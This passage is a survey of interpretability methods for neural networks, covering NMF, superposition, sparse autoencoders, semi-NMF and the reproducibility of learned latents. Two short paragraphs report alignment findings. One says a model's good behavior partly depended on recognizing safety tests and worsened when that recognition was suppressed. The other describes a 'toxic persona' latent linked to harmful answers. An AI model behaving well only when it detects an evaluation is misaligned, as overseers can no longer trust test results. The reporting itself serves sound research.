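- In the third block, one component's weight on a square reflected how many of the opponent's pieces could move there. This would be useful for working out exchanges of pieces.
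- Another component appeared to mark good moves for the player. In one position, it gave a high weight to the square of an undefended enemy queen.

The diagonal moves extend gradually over the layers, which fits the network's design. Each convolution combines information only from adjacent squares, so information about a distant bishop takes several layers to arrive. This is some evidence for the interpretation beyond how the maps look.

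Most components in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of components, or that some components are too complex to understand without first relating them to earlier ones.

The maps may also have been misleading. Drawing weights on a chessboard assumes that each position in the grid describes the corresponding square and the pieces around it. The network's design encourages this, because every block has the shape of a chessboard and adds its results to what the previous block computed for the same square. But the network could still use a corner of the grid to store information about the whole board.

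McGrath and colleagues displayed the components on 50 random positions and found that their interpretations held in most of them. They said that an interpretation would be definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. The component in the third block would be a good candidate for such a test, since a program can count the enemy pieces that can move to a square. A researcher could remove one of those pieces and check whether the weight falls.

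The study therefore shows that a network can have components with recognizable meanings even if it never learned from human examples. It doesn't show that such components are typical, because it presents a few chosen illustrations out of 720.

### When activations can be negative

All these uses of NMF rely on nonnegative activations, which many newer networks don't have. Vogel (2023), in *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning*, lists GELU and tanh alongside ReLU as common activation functions. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, can output values as low as about −0.17, and tanh ranges from −1 to 1. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an account of methods for explaining large vision models, still presents CRAFT with the assumption that activations are nonnegative.

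Several methods make signed activations nonnegative, but each has a drawback. Replacing negative values with zero discards information that the network may use. Adding a constant to every activation preserves the information, but NMF must then divide that constant among the components, as it did with the torso in Donoho and Stodden's Swimmer. Giving each channel separate entries for its positive and negative values, as Hoyer did with photographs, doubles the size of the table.

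Vogel instead built the factorization into the network. A layer computes its output by finding nonnegative weights for a set of learned components. On small image collections, the network classified images about as accurately as an ordinary fully connected network. It takes more time and memory to train because it searches for the weights step by step, and Vogel doesn't propose it as a general replacement.

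Semi-NMF leaves the data unchanged and requires only the codes to be nonnegative, so the data can have either sign (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020, *Deep Matrix Factorizations*). Components can then cancel one another within a channel, which Vogel warns may make them harder to interpret. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies the method to language models.

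By 2026, NMF was one of several alternatives to sparse autoencoders, a more prominent method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, compares sparse autoencoders with NMF, PCA and ICA. Sparse autoencoders can handle signed activations, and they typically learn far more components than the 20 or 36 in the studies of image classifiers and AlphaZero.

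## From 2021: sparse dictionaries for language models

Olah and colleagues had found neurons in an image network that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Language models also contain many of these neurons, which researchers call polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network gives features overlapping directions so that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. If this is right, PCA and the usual form of ICA can't find all the features, because they return at most one component per dimension. Finding them all would require an overcomplete dictionary, which has more elements than dimensions. Such a dictionary allows many codes for the same activation, so the method would also have to favor sparse ones.

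### How features can share dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how two features can share a single dimension. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores only the first minus the second. Applying ReLU to the stored number gives the first feature, and applying it to the number's negative gives the second.

| True features | Stored number | Features read back |
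|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Mistakes occur only when both features are on. If each is on in 1% of inputs, independently, this happens in one input in 10,000. Using the dimension for the first feature alone, and always guessing that the second is off, would cause a mistake in one input in 100. The ReLU is essential, because a decoder without it can only scale and shift the stored number, and so explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

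Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is on, with strength 2, the activation's dot product is 2 with that feature's direction and −1 with each of the others, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. But if all three are on with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are on, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

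*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested whether training produces such arrangements. In one experiment, a small network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them through a final ReLU. When the features were often on, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were on rarely enough, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

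In that experiment, the researchers supplied the features, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that there are more features than dimensions, because neurons can also mix two features whose directions are perpendicular, as the rotated dimensions mixed "cat" and "castle". In that case, rotating back is enough to separate them.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons in the early layers of the Pythia language models responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound word, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other phrases in the data. One would expect this if phrases share neurons in different combinations. But Shi and colleagues point out that Gurnee's team did not try to show that features outnumber neurons.

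Sparsity also determines how many dimensions are enough to recover the features. If at most s features are active at once, a single linear map that recovers every such combination needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as s². A method that searches for the sparsest code needs only about s times a logarithmic factor. Both results assume that the features' directions are known. Finding those directions from activations alone requires further assumptions, and an overcomplete dictionary supplies only candidate directions.

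### One dictionary for all of BERT's layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), a team that included Bruno Olshausen, applied sparse coding to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* extended the idea of discourse atoms from single word vectors to the activations of BERT, a language model with 12 layers. Because each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers produced, the team learned one overcomplete dictionary for all the layers. They required the weights to be nonnegative, allowed the components to have either sign, and used an iterative algorithm to search for each code.

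They interpreted each component by looking at the words where its weight was largest, along with their context. For component 30, the top examples in the input layer were of "left" in several senses. By layer 4, all of them were of the verb, as in "he has left".

To test this reading, Yun and colleagues used texts in which people had marked each word's part of speech. A simple classifier that used only component 30's weight in layer 4 identified the verb "left" with an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. This is good evidence that the weight separates the verb from other uses of "left". But the test covered only that word, so it doesn't show whether the component also responds to verbs such as "departed".

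The same component can need different labels in different layers. From layer 8 onward, one component responded specifically to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". In layers 4 and 6, parentheses and numbers were enough to activate it.

### The sparse autoencoder

Like SPINE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small network instead of a search to compute each code. For an activation x, it computes a code h and a reconstruction x̂:

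h = ReLU(Vx + b)

x̂ = Wh + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix V measures how well x matches each latent's pattern, and b shifts those matches up or down before the ReLU. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W is a latent's direction, as in X ≈ WH, and c is a fixed offset. There are usually several times as many latents as dimensions, and sometimes thousands of times as many.

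Training adjusts V, b, W and c together to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + … + hₖ)

over a large number of activations. Because no entry of h is negative, the second term is the sum of absolute values that most sparse methods use, also called the L1 penalty. As in other sparse methods, the size of the components needs a limit, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually fix the length of each column of W at 1.

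Squared error puts the most weight on the directions along which activations vary most, and these may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve that output instead, by replacing the original activation with its reconstruction and penalizing changes in the predicted words. In one layer, an ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents around a single direction with high variance. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and the activations of later layers had only two. Disrupting that direction anywhere after the first token (a word or piece of a word) barely changed the model's output.

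### One pass instead of a search

Computing the code in one pass is fast but, like Coates and Ng's soft threshold, leaves out the competition in the inner loop of sparse coding. The three directions in a plane show the difference. Suppose the encoder's patterns match the three directions, with no shift, and the first two features each have a strength of 2.

| Method | Code | Share of the activation rebuilt |
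|---|---|---|
| One pass | (1, 1, 0) | half |
| Iterative search with a tiny penalty | almost (2, 2, 0) | almost all |

The two directions partly oppose each other, so the activation's dot product with each is only 1. The inner loop would keep raising both weights because half the activation was still missing. A different encoder can't solve this without causing other errors. To give the first latent a value of 2 whether its feature is on alone or with either of the others, the encoder would have to give it 2 for every activation, including those where the feature is off.

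The simple encoder may still have an advantage for interpretation. Following earlier work at Anthropic, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model's layers mostly apply a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so the model may be unable to use a feature that takes an iterative search to extract. This is a reasonable argument for a weaker encoder, but they didn't test it. Older dictionary methods that search for each code remain a useful comparison, and according to Barez and colleagues, they can still find better dictionaries in some cases.

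### Three ways to make the code sparse

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose only one latent is active and the activation has a strength of 2 along its direction. If the latent's value is h, the loss is (2 − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best value is 1.8, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength even when the latent's direction is correct. Raising λ to turn off more latents also shrinks the ones that stay on.

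TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest matches and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent during training and keeps the full value of any match above it. The table shows each rule applied to four latents whose matches are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2.

| Method | Example setting | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | shift of −0.5 | (2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0) |
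| TopK | k = 2 | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | thresholds of 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 | (3.0, 0, 0.9, 0) |

With TopK, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly, often between 32 and 150. But every token gets the same number, whether it is a comma or a technical term, and a latent can be active or inactive depending on how strong the others are. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so the number can vary and each latent is treated separately, but it is harder to train. Its penalty counts the active latents, and a small change in a threshold usually leaves that count unchanged, so training has to use an approximate gradient.

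JumpReLU has given the best reconstructions for a given number of active latents, though Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make latents more useful. Gated SAEs, an earlier design that computes whether a latent is on separately from how strong it is, often needed only half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for equally good reconstructions. But people who judged the latents without knowing which kind of SAE produced them found the two kinds about equally easy to interpret.

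Another problem is that many latents stop responding to any input. These dead latents don't affect the reconstruction, so training no longer improves them. In large TopK SAEs, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They set each latent's encoder pattern equal to its decoder direction at the start of training, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million.

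### What remains of the parts idea

An SAE's code is nonnegative, so its latents only add their directions, like components in NMF. But the directions can contain negative numbers, so one latent can cancel part of what another adds. Lee and Seung had argued that this can't happen in NMF, where if one component includes a pair of glasses, no other component can remove them.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents a face and the second represents glasses. One latent has the direction (1,1) and another has (0,−1), ignoring the unit-length rule. Their sum is (1,0), a face without glasses. The second latent would be active on faces without glasses, where it cancels the glasses component of the first, but its top examples alone wouldn't reveal this.

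Sparsity makes this less likely, because using a single latent for a bare face is sparser than using the pair. But sparsity also favors wholes over parts. If faces and glasses often occur together, using one latent for the combination is sparser than using one for each. Hoyer similarly got whole faces when he limited how many images each component could appear in. In SAEs, Shi and colleagues connect this gain in sparsity to absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs.

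The nonnegative code is still useful because it prevents a latent from having opposite meanings with opposite signs. In Olshausen and Field's code for photographs, a component could mean a dark-to-light edge or the reverse, depending on the sign of its weight. The additivity argument of 1999 therefore holds for the code but not for the activations it reconstructs. Contributions to those activations can still cancel, which NMF rules out, so sparsity has to discourage it.

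### How latents get their names

As with earlier methods, researchers usually start naming a latent from the inputs on which it is most active. An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to go through, so researchers have a second language model name them. OpenAI researchers introduced a version of this for single neurons in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron based on passages marked with the neuron's activations, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

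Other scores test the description on newly written text. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, had GPT-4o-mini describe a component from its top examples. They then generated five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they recorded the component's highest similarity to the activation at any token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

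This test is lenient in one respect, because the instructions asked for neutral sentences on a completely unrelated topic. If a component responds only to suspension bridges but has the label "bridges", sentences about bridges will probably still score higher than sentences about cooking. Showing that the label is too broad would require sentences about other kinds of bridges.

A description based on inputs also doesn't show how the latent affects the model's output. Researchers can test this by setting the latent to zero and seeing which predictions change, or by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text. For late layers, Shafran and colleagues also based the description itself on the output, using the words whose probabilities the direction would most directly raise or lower.

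To score steering, they had the model continue the phrase "I think that" while intervening along each component's direction and its opposite, at seven strengths each. With eight samples per setting, this gave 112 texts per component. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the described concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so gibberish that repeats the concept scores zero. They kept the best result over all strengths and signs, so the score measures how well a component steers at its best setting. On 50 examples, GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.8).

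### What researchers read in the latents

In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on the residual stream of two small Pythia models. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Their latents got better automatic interpretability scores than single neurons or components from PCA and ICA. One latent responded mainly to apostrophes, and removing it mostly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token, so its inputs and its effect both support calling it an apostrophe latent.

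That year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their main SAE had 4,096 latents, including ones that responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew. A person who rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which found the latents much easier to interpret.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was active, across all levels of activity. The share was 98% when the latent was strongly active and about 25% when it was barely active. The name "Arabic script" therefore fits the latent well when it is strongly active but poorly when it is weakly active. Looking only at the examples with the strongest activity would have hidden this difference.

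A year later, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a middle layer. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead.

One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. The pictures are stronger evidence that the latent represents the bridge than more English examples would be, because they share the subject but not the words. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This confirms that the latent can make the model talk about the bridge,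 but a test at such an extreme value gives little evidence of how the model uses the latent in ordinary text.

Gao and colleagues trained an even larger SAE on GPT-4's activations, with 16 million latents, far more than people can inspect. To measure what the SAE's reconstruction lost, they substituted it for the original activations. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power, so even an SAE with millions of readable latents can leave out much of what a model uses.

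### Newer uses in laboratories

By 2025, companies were using latents to investigate particular behaviors. OpenAI researchers studied why a model trained on incorrect advice in one narrow area began to give harmful answers in others. They compared latent activity before and after this training and found a "toxic persona" latent, whose top examples in ordinary text were often quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing the latent's activity in the original model produced harmful answers, and reducing it in the retrained model made them less common. Because the researchers tested the latent in both directions, its name is better supported than one based on examples alone.

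For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (September 2025), Anthropic searched for latents that became more active on transcripts of safety tests over the course of training. Some represented fake or suspicious content, or tests of AI systems. Suppressing such representations made the model misbehave more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behavior depended on recognizing them as tests.

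Other work extends the dictionary from activations to the computation between them. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. This lets researchers trace how one latent contributes to another. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a version that spans several layers to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that latents for Dallas contributed to latents for Texas, which contributed to latents for Austin. When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Diagrams of these contributions also include the reconstruction errors, because the latents don't account for everything the model computes.

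In 2025, Google released Gemma Scope 2, a large public set of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, so that researchers outside Google could study latents without training their own SAEs.

Some results also cast doubt on whether a feature is always a single direction. In a 2026 report discussed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues examined how a model keeps count while writing text. The count lies along a curve in a space of a few dimensions, and the dictionary breaks the curve into separate latents. A person could correctly label each latent with a range of numbers and still miss that together they represent one continuous quantity.

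### Matrix factorization again

SAEs with millions of latents need a lot of data, which is one reason some researchers returned to matrix factorization. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applied semi-NMF, with an L1 penalty to keep the codes sparse, to the signed activations of a model that processes images and text. To describe a new image, the method searches for the best code instead of computing it in one pass.

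Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the activations of MLP neurons in language models. An MLP is the part of a layer in which each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each column of X contains the neurons' activations at one token. Each component is a pattern of neurons, and its code, a row of H, lists how strongly the component contributes at each token. The largest entries in that row identify the component's top examples, so no separate search is needed.

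The algorithm alternates between two updates. With H fixed, least squares gives the best W directly. With W fixed, it updates the codes by

H ← H × √( ([WᵀX]₊ + [WᵀW]₋H) / ([WᵀX]₋ + [WᵀW]₊H) )

where [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries, [ ]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones, and the division and square root are entrywise. This adapts Lee and Seung's rule to signed numbers. Everything that favors a larger weight is in the numerator and everything that favors a smaller one is in the denominator, so the ratio can't be negative. Suppose there is one component, (1,−1), and the activation is (3,−1). The match is 4 and the component's match with itself is 2. Starting from 1, the weight becomes √(4/2), or 1.41, then 1.68, and approaches the correct value of 2.

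After each step, the method keeps only the 1% of neurons with the largest entries in each component (5% for the small model GPT-2). This makes the components sparse, whereas an SAE makes the code sparse and leaves the directions dense. Hoyer's experiments with faces had shown how much that choice can matter. With sparse components, each one refers to a limited group of neurons, which a researcher can examine or change.

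### The comparison with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues chose 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They extracted 100 to 400 components from several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They compared these components with a random sample of 100 latents from large public SAEs, and with SAEs that had only 100 latents and were trained on the same 200 sentences.

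In Llama and Gemma, more than three-quarters of the semi-NMF components were more similar to sentences that fit their descriptions than to neutral ones. They scored about as well as the public SAEs or better, and they outscored the small SAEs. In steering, semi-NMF did better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences about a concept.

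The absolute scores were modest, however. In Llama, semi-NMF's average combined score for steering and fluency ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in the best layer, out of a possible 2.

The small SAEs were also a weak baseline. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them to find good settings, but with so little data, the SAEs tended to have either too many active latents or many dead ones. The public SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had to cover text in general, while semi-NMF only had to describe sentences written to express a few concepts clearly. The results are good evidence that semi-NMF works well on small, focused collections of text, but they don't show that it would find better components than an SAE across everything a model can represent.

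### Neurons that add and subtract

The sparse components also let Shafran and colleagues examine how a model combines neurons. In GPT-2, they found a component for each day of the week. The seven components shared some neurons, and each also had its own. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified each group of neurons after the words "I think that". The table shows how this changed the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

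| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's own | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday's own | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday's own | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday's own | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday's own | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday's own | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday's own | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

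The shared neurons promote weekdays in general, and each day's own neurons then select among them, relying heavily on subtraction. Tuesday's own neurons barely raise "Tuesday" and mostly lower the other six days. The neurons resemble reusable parts of a whole, but they subtract as well as add, even though the code that found them was nonnegative.

To look for broader groups, Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF repeatedly to the components, using fewer components each time. In the data about time, the components for individual days merged into groups such as the weekend, and then into one for days of the week. On 873 more varied sentences, they tested whether a broad component had the same effects as the narrower ones it combined. The effects partly matched in Llama, where 46% of the tokens that the narrow components promoted most were also among the broad one's top 50, compared with 5%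 for unrelated components.

Shafran and colleagues didn't test the method with thousands of components, and Barez and colleagues report that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs are still limited. ICA may also be worth revisiting. Cunningham and colleagues found it no better than SAEs, but Liu and Han reported in 2026 that it can perform about as well. They attributed the earlier results to implementations that didn't suit the size and statistics of language model activations.

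## From 2023: tests of sparse features in language models

Researchers usually name the latents of an SAE from a single training run. Training starts from random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. The seed doesn't change the language model, so if latents correspond to features of the model, a second run with a different seed should find the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the random seed affects which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the seed differed.

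The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose had to match latents between the two SAEs. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoders' patterns and once with the decoders' directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

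SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some latents without a counterpart were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which passages activated it, compared with an average of 0.72. But the latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but another run may not find a latent even if it has a good description.

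Overlap was higher among L1 SAEs than among TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 SAEs with fewer latents, found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it, which weakens the hope that a large enough dictionary will settle on the true features.

### Stable and unstable latents

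Comparing two runs can't show how often a latent reappears across many runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. More than a third of the latents fell in between.

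They also compared types of SAE on that layer. The table shows three with similar numbers of active latents.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 SAE was by far the most repeatable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Choosing an SAE for reconstruction accuracy alone may therefore give less repeatable latents.

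Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents mattered by setting some latents to zero and measuring how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions became. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, so the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable ones. Removing stable latents still did much more harm on both measures.

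The descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Unstable latents thus tended to respond to spelling, punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones responded more often to grammar or meaning.

### Different directions in the same space

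An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many ways to describe something real. In the second case, two SAEs would describe the same plane using different directions, which is the rotation problem again but confined to one part of the activation space.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such shared spaces by summarizing the directions of one SAE's unstable latents with a smaller number of perpendicular directions, much as PCA would. This summary also described the unstable latents of the other SAEs accurately, so the space these latents occupied stayed largely the same from run to run.

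An experiment on artificial data showed that this mechanism can produce unstable latents. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 true components, 80 with their own directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight components. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 components almost perfectly on every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true components poorly.

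In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions by one measure of effective dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Their space was smaller, but it still had far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism explains every unstable latent.

With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Combining runs did help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an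 ordinary one, with more stable latents, but the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

### Latents with close neighbors

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to identify stable latents with less compute. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds and tried to predict stability from six measurements of a single SAE. One measurement was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary.

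Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding alone ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking by how often a latent was active did so only 61% of the time, and combining all six measurements did so 87% of the time.

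Because crowding and stability both depend on similarity between directions, a latent in a crowded region might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a nearby direction that isn't its real counterpart. To check for this, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents were active. The typical correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. The second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. The matches were therefore genuine, at least in the sense that both latents were active on the same tokens.

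This is evidence that the stable latents are not arbitrary choices within a shared space. It doesn't refute Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation, which was about the latents that don't reappear. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to represent, but they haven't tested this by changing the latents and measuring the effect on the model.

Their results also show that stability can drop sharply when more latents are active per token. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents were stable. With 256, only 3.4% were, and most latents were dead. Even among the latents that weren't dead, only about 16% were stable. All the SAEs saw the data in the same order, which probably increased their agreement.

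### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

One can restrict the directions an SAE can learn instead of sorting stable latents from unstable ones after training. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks that process images, requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. An ordinary SAE can learn any direction, including ones in which the network never produces an activation.

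Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so k-means was first used to reduce the data to 32,000 typical activations. A relaxed version lets each component move a small distance from these averages. The table compares this version with a TopK SAE and semi-NMF on DINOv2, an image network, using 2,000 components. Stability here is the average similarity between matched components from different runs.

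| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was as repeatable as the matrix factorization and reconstructed the activations almost as well as the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects each, such as different gems, ran them through image networks, and measured how accurately the best single latent for each object indicated its presence. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE.

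The drawbacks include an extra clustering step and nearly identical components in the dictionary, with a similarity of up to 0.97 between the closest pair, compared with 0.73 for TopK. The restriction also rules out some correct answers. For example, the left and right parts of the mixed images (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2) aren't averages of those images, so a strict archetypal method can't find them. It needs examples in which each component appears nearly alone, and the relaxation helps only if the true components are close to averages of the data.

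Some of the stability may also come from the components' starting values. In the published code, the components start as copies of the k-means averages instead of random directions, so two runs that use the same averages have identical dictionaries before training begins. Belford and colleagues had warned that fixed starting values can make topic models repeatable without making them better. The collages partly address this concern, but they're much simpler than natural images, and Fel and colleagues didn't test the method on language models.

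### Bigger dictionaries, different units

Even if training an SAE always produced the same latents, they would still depend on how many the researcher chose. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, one to digits, and one to encoded ordinary text. If the smaller SAE only gives a coarser view, researchers could use whichever level of detail suits them, but it might also miss some features.

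In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from one to another. They used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction because the latent supplied information the smaller SAE had missed. In other cases it made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined dictionary counted it twice.

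A latent from the larger SAE usually helped if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For instance, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the SAE with 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. So the smaller SAE was missing information about "make sure" rather than representing the phrase with a broader latent.

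Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with one. The larger SAE's code is sparser, so training favors it, even though the model represents color and shape separately.

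### Taking latents apart

If latents are combinations, they should be decomposable. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. In the notation X ≈ WH, the columns of the new X were the old dictionary's components. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each original latent.

A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. To check the pieces, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of them and asked which of five original latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

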